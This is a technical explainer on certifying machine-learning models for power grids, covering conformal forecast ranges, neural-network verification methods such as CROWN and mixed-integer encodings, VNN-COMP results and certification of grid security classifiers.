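Conformal prediction builds a range from a record of past errors and needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Suppose a utility has 99 past forecast errors for a wind farm. It sorts them by size, ignoring the sign, and takes the 95th smallest, say 12 MW. If the next forecast is 80 MW, the range is 68 to 92 MW.

This gives 95% coverage (the share of cases in which the range contains the true value) if all orderings of the 100 errors, the 99 old ones and the new, unknown one, are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% chance that its rank is 95 or lower and it is no larger than 12 MW.

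With $m$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the rule is to take the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (m + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, give the condition for such an error to exist: $m$ has to be at least $(1 - \alpha)/\alpha$, which is 19 for 95% coverage.

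A deterministic certificate can use such a range as its uncertainty set. If a verifier proves that a model's output is acceptable for all wind power values from 68 to 92 MW, the output is acceptable with at least 95% probability. This probability is an average over many possible records of errors as well as many hours. For a particular record of 99 errors, the true coverage can easily be two percentage points higher or lower.

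When ten wind farms each have a 95% range, it is much less certain that all ten will be inside their ranges at once. The union bound limits the chance of at least one miss to the sum of the separate chances, here 10 × 5%, so the joint guarantee is only 50%. A 95% joint guarantee requires a 99.5% range for each farm, which takes at least 199 past errors per farm. With exactly 199, the largest recorded error sets the width, so one hour with an unusually large error can make the range too wide to be useful.

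A simpler method is often available. For each past hour, the utility can divide each farm's error by that farm's capacity and record only the largest of the ten results. The 95th smallest of 99 such numbers gives ranges that cover all ten farms at the same time with 95% probability.

### When the past stops resembling the present

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the errors in time would not change their joint probability. Weather violates this assumption because a forecast that misses a storm at three o'clock will probably miss it at four, and errors are larger on windy days than on calm ones. New solar farms, rerouted lines and retrained forecasting models also violate it.

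Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, use a bound on the damage:

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_\tau p_\tau d_\tau$$

Here $p_\tau$ is the weight the method gives to past error $\tau$, and $d_\tau$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data changes if the new case and the old one trade places. If $d_\tau$ averages 0.1, a 90% range is still guaranteed to contain the true value about 80% of the time. On a real grid $d_\tau$ is hard to know, so the formula is mostly useful as advice to give more weight to past hours that resemble the coming one.

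Forecast ranges that cover the right share of outcomes on average can still cover far too few in some conditions. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) tested six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. After conformal correction, every method's day-ahead 90% ranges covered close to 90% of outcomes overall. But for ARIMA, a standard statistical model, coverage at forecast wind speeds above 11 m/s was only 53% at one farm and 65% at the other, which coverage of 96 to 97% in calm hours offset in the average. Correcting each band of wind speeds separately brought every method to between 87 and 92% in high winds and made the ranges slightly narrower on average. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (Gangwar, Bains and Brahma, 2026) applies the same idea to sunlight, with a separate correction for each hour of the day.

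Separate corrections work only if the forecast puts the hour in the right band. The forecast had predicted moderate wind for 16% of the periods that turned out to be very windy, and in those periods coverage fell to about 55% with or without the corrections. More than 90% of the energy that the original ranges missed in high winds was above the range, so a line taking wind power away from the farm would carry more power than the uncertainty set allowed for.

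Demand can also shift. At the computing cluster that Yao and colleagues studied, use rose in mid-May and stayed high. A forecasting model based on decision trees had learned mostly from the quieter months, and its nominal 90% ranges for the day ahead covered only 63.4% of outcomes. Correcting the ranges with errors from the previous 14 days under similar workloads raised coverage to 87.3%.

### What adaptive methods still guarantee

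Adaptive conformal inference gives up exchangeability and adjusts the ranges after every outcome. As Gibbs and Candès (2021) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, its long-run coverage is right for any sequence of data whatsoever. The rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is a step size, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider next range. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, and it takes nine hits to bring it back.

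The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and has to miss. So $\alpha_t$ can never drift far outside 0 to 1, and the running total of misses can never drift far from its target. Over $T$ outcomes, the miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

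With the numbers above and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this is 1 percentage point after a year of hourly outcomes but 13 points after a month. All the misses may also fall on stormy days. An infinitely wide range is useless as an uncertainty set. A 2022 follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, gives bounds for shorter periods too, but they also assume that the errors have a smooth enough distribution.

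Both weaknesses appear in energy data. For individual solar sites in Texas, an adaptive method that Moradi and colleagues tested reached only 72.8% coverage against a target of 90%. With the largest step size they tried, 0.001, the formula permits a shortfall of more than 20 percentage points over roughly 3,700 daylight hours, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. Large steps can instead make the ranges very wide. At one of the wind farms, Somers found that a step size of 0.05 achieved 90% coverage a day ahead, but with ranges 71% of the farm's capacity wide. Ordinary conformal correction of the same forecast needed 41%. More elaborate schemes can do better. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports narrower ranges than an earlier adaptive method for electricity demand in Ordos, China, with coverage still close to 90%.

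### The price of honest ranges

The table gives results for day-ahead ranges with a 90% target, before and after conformal correction.

| Forecast | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solar sites in Texas (Moradi and colleagues) | 47.9% | 90.1% | 21% of capacity | 47% of capacity |
| All Texas solar sites combined (Moradi and colleagues) | 77.5% | 90.1% | 19% of capacity | 22% of capacity |
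| Kelmarsh wind farm, decision trees (Somers) | 83% | 90% | 38% of capacity | 41% of capacity |
| Kelmarsh wind farm, ARIMA (Somers) | 92% | 90% | 90% of capacity | 81% of capacity |
| AI computing cluster, neural network (Yao and colleagues) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 10.9 kW | 12.6 kW |

For single solar sites, the true output would have fallen more than half the time outside the uncertainty set of a certificate based on the original ranges. After correction, the set for a 100 MW site is 47 MW wide, and it may well be impossible to certify a model over a range that large. Combining sites helps a lot because local errors partly cancel, so certification is more likely to succeed for decisions about a whole region than for decisions about the line next to one solar farm.

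Forecasts of total demand have much narrower uncertainty ranges. For New York State, Zhai and colleagues applied conformal ranges to 111,010 hours between 2014 and August 2026. The ranges covered 89.5% of outcomes and were 1,017 MW wide on average, about 6% of the forecast. Yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019.

That swing is far too large for independent errors. With a year of hourly data for correction and another for testing, the usual formula for exchangeable errors puts coverage between 89.1% and 90.9% in 95% of cases. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) makes this point with demand in New England and judges coverage by resampling blocks of consecutive hours instead. A single year, good or bad, therefore gives an operator only weak evidence about whether the ranges work.

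### Errors that someone chooses

All these probabilities describe how often errors occurred when nobody was interfering. If ten meters have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the chance that all ten read at least 1% high at the same moment is about 4 in 10¹⁷. Someone who controls the ten meters can make this happen at will, however much historical data supports the estimate.

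Conformal ranges are also vulnerable to attack. An attacker who falsifies a reading after seeing the range can put the true value outside it every time, because the new error no longer has a random rank. An attacker can also tamper with old records. If five of the 99 past errors are replaced with huge ones, the 95th smallest, which sets the width of the range, is one of the five, so the attacker controls the width. Adaptive methods keep their guarantee because it holds for any sequence, but a 10% miss rate still allows 876 hours of misses a year, and the attacker can choose when they occur.

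A deterministic certificate over a box holds for any errors inside the box, whether they come from noise or an attacker. Whether an attacker's errors stay inside it depends on which instruments the attacker can reach and what the control centre's checks would detect, and coordinated changes can get past those checks. An uncertainty set meant to cover attacks should start from the instruments the attacker can reach. For example, it could allow any values from the meters of one substation and normal errors everywhere else.

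### From calibrated instruments to trustworthy models

Traceable calibration shows how large an instrument's error can be, but a model that uses the readings adds its own error. Negri ran a neural network that estimates a battery's charge on many randomly perturbed copies of its voltage and current readings, and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty of the estimate. With sensor errors of ±1%, the resulting 95% range overlapped the reference value's range at 99.7% of time steps. With ±0.1%, the overlap fell to 58.5%, because smaller sensor errors narrowed the range without reducing the network's own error. Any uncertainty set for a model's output that is derived from instrument data alone has this problem.

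Negri's simulations of substation load draw a new error for each reading. This models random noise but not a transformer's steady bias, so the simulations understate how wrong a week's total can be.

European measurement institutes are trying to turn such checks into a common procedure. GridData (Metrology for Reliable Power Grid Data Analytics), a 36-month project that began in June 2025, covers both the quality of grid sensor data and the validation of the methods, including AI, that use them. Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026) published the project's first outline in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*, using forecasts of overloads in Dutch distribution grids as the example. They argue that one test on a fixed set of inputs cannot validate a model whose inputs keep changing. In their draft, they call for tracing the uncertainty of each input through the trained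 model, including correlations over time and between variables. They also call for continuously monitoring whether the inputs still resemble the training data, and for searching for the worst inputs within their uncertainties.

Kok and colleagues warn that repairing a biased meter can make forecasts worse if the model learned from the biased readings. They also warn that if operators have always acted in time to prevent overloads, a model trained on the records may never predict one, because the records contain none. They therefore want the training data to show what would have happened without the intervention, although this is an estimate with its own uncertainty. They also want experts to list influences for which there may be no data, such as snow on solar panels or a televised match.

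The framework isn't ready for use as a standard. The published results are only an illustration, comparing two forecasting models on data from the Dutch grid company Alliander. At a workshop on 4 November 2026, GridData presented work on detecting unreliable measurements as they arrive and on modelling the errors of phasor measurement units. Full test reports are due by the end of the project in May 2028.

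## How a verifier proves a bound on a neural network

A verifier computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in an uncertainty set, because the set contains infinitely many inputs and they can't be checked one at a time. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows why some methods are fast and others are exact.

### A network with two hidden units

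Suppose a network scores the security of a grid from two scaled readings, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\ 0), \qquad s = 0.8 - h_1 - h_2$$

It outputs "safe" if $s$ is positive. For the readings as received, $h_1$ is 0.4, $h_2$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.3. If each reading may be wrong by up to $e = 0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. A certificate must show that $s$ stays positive everywhere in this box.

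Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. Here $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is at most 0.6 and $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0.3, so $s$ is at least 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. This bound leaves open whether the true minimum of $s$ is above or below zero. It is too low because it combines the worst cases $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0.3$, which cannot occur together, since the first requires $x_2 = 0.5$ and the second requires $x_2 = 0.3$.

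A linear relaxation loses less because it keeps the inputs in the formula. The sum inside $h_1$ never falls below 0.2, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ throughout the box. The second unit is undecided, meaning that it is zero for some inputs in the box and positive for others. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and over that range a straight line lies on or above $h_2$:

$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.075$$

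Substituting both expressions gives $s \ge 1.225 - 1.75x_1 - 0.25x_2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where it equals 0.05. The score is therefore positive everywhere in the box, and the certificate holds.

The line still overestimates $h_2$ in the middle of its range. Splitting on the undecided unit removes this error. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $s = 1.3 - 2x_1$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $s = 1.3 - x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.2. The overall minimum is 0.1, and the network produces that score at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, so no better bound exists.

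| Method | Lower bound on $s$ at $e = 0.1$ | Bound as $e$ grows | Certifies errors up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.10 | $0.3 - 4e$ | 0.075 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | $0.35 - 3e$ (for $e$ from 0.05 to 0.2) | 0.117 |
| Splitting | 0.10 | $0.3 - 2e$ | 0.150 |

An engineer who used only interval arithmetic would conclude that the network needs meters twice as accurate as it really does.

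### An exact encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Grid operators already use it to decide which power stations to start. It can represent a ReLU unit exactly. If the unit's input $a$ lies between a negative limit $\ell$ and a positive limit $u$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le uz, \qquad h \le a - \ell(1 - z), \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

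The inequalities force $h$ to equal $a$ when $z = 1$ and to equal zero when $z = 0$. A solver that minimises $s$ under these constraints returns the exact minimum, 0.1. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same encoding in reverse, to find the smallest error that changes a network's answer. In the example, that error is 0.15.

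If $z$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on $h$ combine into the straight line of the linear relaxation, and the minimum drops back to 0.05. Solvers start from this relaxed problem and then fix the values of $z$ a few at a time, so they also work by splitting.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used this encoding to certify security classifiers. It becomes slow on harder problems. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) reports that earlier work on AC-OPF proxies needed up to five hours even for small grids.

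### Why undecided units are expensive

Each undecided unit can be on or off, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. Good bounds let the verifier rule out most combinations without examining them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with $n$.

The number of undecided units depends on the uncertainty set as well as the network. In the example, neither unit is undecided while $e$ is below 0.05, so the network follows a single linear formula and the linear method is exact. Above 0.05 one unit is undecided, and above 0.2 both are. The wide forecast ranges for a single solar farm are therefore much harder to certify than a 1% meter error. In a deep network, loose limits in one layer also leave more units undecided in the next.

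Undecided units that depend on each other are especially hard to bound. One of the test constructions by Troxell and colleagues subtracts two units that share an input. In a simple case, $\max(t + 0.5, 0) - \max(t - 0.5, 0)$ is never negative, because the first term is at least as large as the second. Yet if $t$ ranges from −1 to 1, the best linear relaxation that treats the units separately gives a lower bound of −0.125. A verifier that doesn't split can therefore fail to certify a network with hundreds of such pairs, even when the network is robust.

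Some verifiers describe all possible outputs as a geometric set instead of computing limits. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets, which consist of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far the set extends in each direction. A star set passes through a layer's weighted sums exactly, but an exact calculation must split it in two at undecided units, so the amount of computation grows exponentially here as well.

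### The CROWN family

α,β-CROWN, which has won the yearly VNN-COMP contest repeatedly, builds on the linear relaxation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. For every undecided unit it uses a line below and a line above:

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \max(a, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - \ell}\,(a - \ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

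The verifier starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then writes each $a$ in terms of the layer before and repeats the step until only the inputs remain:

$$s \ge c^\top x + d \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

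Over a box, this expression is smallest at the corner where inputs with positive coefficients take their lowest values and inputs with negative coefficients take their highest. The same procedure gives the limits $\ell$ and $u$ of each hidden unit, with that unit treated as the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

The original CROWN method fixes the slope $\alpha$ by a simple rule, while α-CROWN searches for the slope that gives the tightest bound. In the example, the slope affects only the upper bound on the score, because the lower bound uses only the upper line for $h_2$. At $e = 0.1$ the upper bound is $s \le 0.6 - 0.1\alpha$, so a slope of 0 gives 0.6 and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, the exact maximum. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof holds whenever the search stops.

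β-CROWN adds splitting. In the branch with $x_1 \le x_2$, the bound of 0.2 ignored the branch's own condition, since its worst corner has $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. β-CROWN adds the term $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ to the score, with $\beta \ge 0$. The term is never positive inside the branch, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on $s$. The bound becomes $0.2 + 0.1\beta$ for $\beta$ up to 1, where it reaches the branch's exact minimum of 0.3. Because the condition has turned into ordinary arithmetic, a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many branches in parallel.

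This procedure of splitting a problem, bounding each part and discarding the parts already proved is called branch and bound. A verifier can also split the input box. At $e = 0.14$, a single relaxation of the example gives a bound of −0.07, which leaves the property undecided. Li and colleagues describe a rule that splits the input whose coefficient times its range is largest, here $x_1$. Cutting $x_1$ at 0.5 gives a bound of 0.18 for the lower half and −0.007 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half at 0.57 gives bounds of 0.13 and 0.02, so all three pieces now have positive bounds and the proof is complete. Splitting the input box works well for a handful of inputs. For a grid with hundreds of loads, halving every range just once would produce far too many pieces to check, so splitting on units is usually better.

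In practice, α,β-CROWN starts with an attack. At $e = 0.16$, the attack would raise $x_1$ to 0.66 and find a score of −0.02, which would end the verification. If the attack fails, the verifier tries one pass of bound propagation. If that pass is inconclusive, it starts splitting and continues until it finishes or runs out of time.

All these methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, provided the arithmetic is exact and the program has no bugs. Interval arithmetic and a single linear relaxation are incomplete, because they leave some questions open however long they run. Splitting on units is complete for ReLU networks, because a network has finitely many units to split. Splitting the input box may never finish, because if the lowest score is exactly zero, the pieces around the point where it occurs may stay undecided however small they become.

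### Curved functions and grid limits

To check an OPF proxy against line limits, a verifier also has to bound the products of voltages and the sines in the power flow equations. For a product of two quantities in known ranges, Li and colleagues use planes such as

$$\ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; \ell_y x + u_x y - u_x \ell_y$$

If two voltages both lie between 0.95 and 1.05 pu, either plane bounding their product is off by at most 0.01. Halving both ranges reduces this maximum error to 0.0025. The verifier bounds a sine with chords and tangents. Between 0 and 30 degrees, the chord is below the curve by at most about 0.009.

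Splitting a ReLU unit once makes its bounds exact, but each split of a curved function only tightens the bounds. GenBaB, part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Given enough time, a verifier can then prove a limit that holds with some margin, but it may never prove one that holds with no margin.

Grid problems have two other features that standard verifiers were not designed for. One is the number of limits, since a single recommendation may have to respect thousands. Chevalier and colleagues use the identity

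$$\min(x, y) = x - \max(x - y, 0)$$

to append extra ReLU layers that compute the smallest margin across all the limits. A thousand limits take 999 extra units, and the verifier then proves one statement instead of a thousand. The other feature is physical constraints such as the power balance. Chevalier and colleagues attach these to the score with multipliers, in the same way as β-CROWN treats a split. On DC-OPF proxies, their changes made verification in some cases more than 100 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver.

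### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. Software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input, runs the network, repeats this thousands of times and reports the majority answer. If the network has two possible answers and gives the majority one with probability $p$ under this noise, the majority answer is the same for every input within a distance

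$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian quantity (with mean zero) falls with probability $p$. It is 1.5 for $p = 0.933$. The formula holds because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies. The move does the most damage when a flat boundary separates the two answers and the cloud heads straight for it, and $R$ is the distance at which the vote would then be tied.

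In the worked example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the network answers "safe" for 93.3% of noisy copies, so $R$ is 0.15. Software has to estimate $p$ from a sample, and 10,000 runs could establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.925, which reduces $R$ to 0.144. $R$ is a straight-line distance, and a corner of the box, where both readings are wrong by $e$, is $1.41e$ away. Smoothing therefore certifies errors of up to about 0.10 in each reading, more than interval arithmetic does but less than the linear relaxation does.

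Randomized smoothing works the same way on any classifier, including very large networks and decision trees. One drawback is computing time. For every new reading, certifying a radius of $2\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence takes about 300 runs that all agree, $3\sigma$ takes about 5,100, and $4\sigma$ about 218,000.

The number of readings is a more serious obstacle. If 1,000 readings may each be wrong by 0.01, a corner of the error box is 0.32 from its center. Even a radius of $3\sigma$ then requires noise of about 0.1 on every reading, ten times the meter error, and a classifier may well be useless with that much noise. Independent noise also violates the power balance, so the network would be classifying states that cannot occur. The certificate also covers only the majority vote, which can miss a narrow unsafe region because most noisy copies of a state inside it land outside.

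Tumlin and colleagues offer another sampling method for networks too large for exact analysis. It draws inputs from the uncertainty set and applies conformal prediction to the outputs. Like other conformal ranges, the resulting range does not hold against an attacker.

### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP includes a power-flow benchmark proposed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each problem joins an AC-OPF proxy to formulas that compute how far the proxy's answer violates the power balance or the limits on lines, generators or voltages. The verifier must show that the worst-case violation stays below a threshold for all load values in a given box. The nine networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and their inputs are the active and reactive power of between 11 and 201 loads. The time limit averages ten minutes per problem.

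α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 68 in 2026. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' 2026 results for six verifiers.

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
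| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits the problem into subproblems. It proved 17 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 62, so most of these proofs seem to depend on branch and bound. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

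These results show that verifiers can handle the physics of AC power flow on medium-sized test grids, but not that the proxies are fit for use. The benchmark's designers tuned the size of each box and each threshold so that a simple attack would fail, rather than basing them on what an operator could tolerate. They also acknowledge that their load changes do not exactly follow physical laws. Ten minutes is far too long to certify each new SCADA reading.

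A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled 123 of 200 problems on two transformers, the type of network used in language models, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Across the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

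### When the verifier is wrong

A bug can make a verifier issue false certificates, as it did in Leino and colleagues' certifier. The competition provides some evidence of how often this happens. In 2025 it included 50 problems based on SoundnessBench, all with hidden counterexamples, so any proof had to be wrong. NeuralSAT incorrectly reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, another verifier, 18. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50.

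Those 30 false proofs earned full points under the strictest scoring rule, which accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' own machine. The organisers had found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines round differently. They counted 62 incorrect results in the main track under the strict rule and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox, which its developer describes as unsound, accounted for 437 of the 495. It samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Under the strict rule, it received credit for 54 "proofs" on the power-flow benchmark. A competition score is thus weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, since judges can penalise a false proof only if some other tool finds the counterexample.

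In 2026 the judges required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the input set. If the network's output fell short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The judges recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the main track, counting both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

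SoundnessBench detects verifiers that claim to prove false properties. Troxell and colleagues test for the opposite failure, where a verifier fails to prove a true property, using networks that are robust by construction. Any counterexample reported for these networks must be false, and any timeout is a missed proof. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

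Rounding is the easier of the two weaknesses to guard against. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. An engineer can also require the proof to leave a margin. If a network gives line flows in per unit on a base of 100 MW, the competition's tolerance of 0.0001 is 0.01 MW, so a margin of 1 MW is a hundred times the tolerance. Such a margin protects against ordinary rounding errors, but not if someone has altered the network's weights to magnify them.

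The strongest defence against bugs is to prove the verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of a verifier called VERAPAK that cuts the input box into pieces. If the program had lost the piece between 0.57 and 0.64 in the example with $e = 0.14$, it would have reported a proof without examining the worst input. Davis and colleagues proved that the pieces always add up to the original box and that the program eventually stops. Their proof treats numbers as exact, so they also ran the real program on many generated inputs to check that it behaves as the proof assumes. The proof does not cover the separate tools that VERAPAK calls to judge each piece.

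A verifier can instead output its proof for a second, much simpler program to check. For the worked example at $e = 0.1$, the proof would contain the split on $h_2$ and a bound for each branch, and the checker would need only a few additions and multiplications. As long as the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier could then cause a rejected proof but not a false certificate. Davis and colleagues cite a formally verified checker of this kind for the verifier Marabou. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

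## Certifying judgements of whether a grid state is secure

A security classifier predicts whether a grid in a given operating state would stay within its limits if any single component failed. The conventional method is to remove each component in turn from a model of the grid and calculate what happens. The three-bus grid has three lines, so it needs three such calculations. Losing A–C or B–C leaves one line to carry the city's whole demand. If every line has a limit of 500 MW, the grid is therefore N-1 secure as long as the city draws no more than 500 MW, and a classifier would have to learn that threshold from examples.

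A national grid has thousands of components, and operators want to check many forecasts of wind and demand, so they have to run many calculations. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis timed a full check of a 14-bus grid, covering both N-1 security and stability after small disturbances. The check took 0.22 seconds per state, and their neural network took 0.00007 seconds, about 3,000 times less.

A false "safe" costs far more than a false "unsafe". A false "unsafe" leads to an unnecessary redispatch or a more detailed study, but after a false "safe" nobody acts, and the next fault may cause a blackout. For example, if a needless redispatch costs €900 and missing an insecure state costs €900,000 on average, the classifier should label a state "safe" only when the probability that it is insecure is below about 0.1%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used standard training, which gives both errors the same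 weight. They counted an exact tie between the two outputs as "unsafe", but such ties hardly ever occur.

### How far one answer extends

The networks in this founding study output two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the higher score wins. To find out how far a "safe" answer extends around a state $x_{\text{ref}}$, a solver looks for the nearest input that changes it:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x_{\text{ref},i}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}}(x) \ge s_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

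Every state closer than this $\varepsilon$ gets the same classification. The inputs run from 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is a share of each generator's or load's range. An operator can convert the result to megawatts. For example, the network might classify the grid as safe whenever generator 1 produces 50 to 100 MW and generator 2 produces 30 to 80 MW. The region is a cube, so it stops growing in every direction as soon as the classification changes in one of them, and it can be much smaller than the full set of states classified as safe.

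The 9-bus grid in the study has three generators, a wind farm of up to 300 MW and one load that varies between 0 and 200 MW. A state counts as safe if DC power flow stays within the limits after the loss of any one of six lines. The network does not receive the output of generator 1, because that generator makes up whatever difference remains between load and other generation. Its limits still rule out some inputs:

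$$P_1^{\min} \le \text{total load} - \text{all other generation} \le P_1^{\max}$$

The power balance constraint matters a lot when the solver looks for extreme cases. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis computed the largest wind output at which the neural network would classify any state as safe. Without the constraint, the result was 97.4% of the wind farm's capacity, in a state where generator 1 would have had to absorb unused wind power. With the constraint, it was 90.3%, against a true value of 92.5%. For the same reason, adding the constraint enlarged the "unsafe" region they could prove on the 162-bus grid.

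True values are available for these cases because DC-OPF is convex, so a solver can prove how far an unsafe state is from the nearest secure one. Such exact values are generally not available for AC power flow.

### Proving something about a simpler network

The neural network for the 162-bus system has 17 inputs and 400 hidden units. When the network kept all its weights, the solver had not produced a result after 50 minutes. After the researchers set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network, the proof with the power balance took 22 seconds. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* confirms that exact methods of this kind still work mainly on networks of moderate size.

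Pruning produces a different network, which can behave worse. On the 9-bus grid, pruning cut the proof time from 473 seconds to 2.1, but accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, and the number of unsafe test states that the network called safe rose from 11 to 15 out of 1,174. The pruned network's guaranteed "safe" region also extends past the true security boundary, while the full network's region stops slightly short of it. The half-point drop in accuracy does not show that the pruned network errs by calling unsafe states safe.

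### When the answer should change

When a small input change flipped the security judgement, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis simulated the altered grid state to check whether it had actually crossed the security boundary or was an adversarial example.

One such example comes from the 14-bus grid, where the classifier's inputs are the outputs of four generators. The network correctly classified a state as safe with two generators at full output, one at 44.4% of its range and one at 77.8%. Lowering all four by half a percentage point changed the classification to "unsafe", although the state was still secure. The study lists two more cases where a small input change wrongly turned "safe" into "unsafe". It gives the size of these input changes as 1%, but the printed inputs differ by 2.5 percentage points.

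Adversarial examples are also useful training data, because the simulation supplies the correct answer for each one. On the 9-bus grid, the researchers searched around 8,500 training states for adversarial examples and added the resulting 1,152 to the training set. Accuracy on separate test states rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states with an adversarial example within 1% fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and the share with one within 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. For changes larger than 1%, the total share of states whose answer could flip stayed about the same. Many of those flips were true crossings, which retraining should not remove.

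However, the search only detects changes in the network's classification, so it misses the error when the network classifies every state in a box as "safe" but some are unsafe. This happens with the pruned 9-bus network near the edge of its "safe" region.

### Accuracy for each kind of state

Safe states are so rare on the 14-bus grid that always answering "unsafe" would score almost as well as the trained network, so overall accuracy is not very informative. For the pruned networks in the study, the table separately counts unsafe states judged safe and safe states judged unsafe.

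| Grid and security criterion | Safe states called unsafe | Unsafe states called safe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, DC, N-1 | 18 of 326 (5.5%) | 15 of 1,174 (1.3%) | 97.8% |
| 162 buses, DC, N-1 | 6 of 1,507 (0.4%) | 11 of 1,493 (0.7%) | 99.4% |
| 14 buses, AC, N-1 and small disturbances | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0 of 1,485 | 99.8% |
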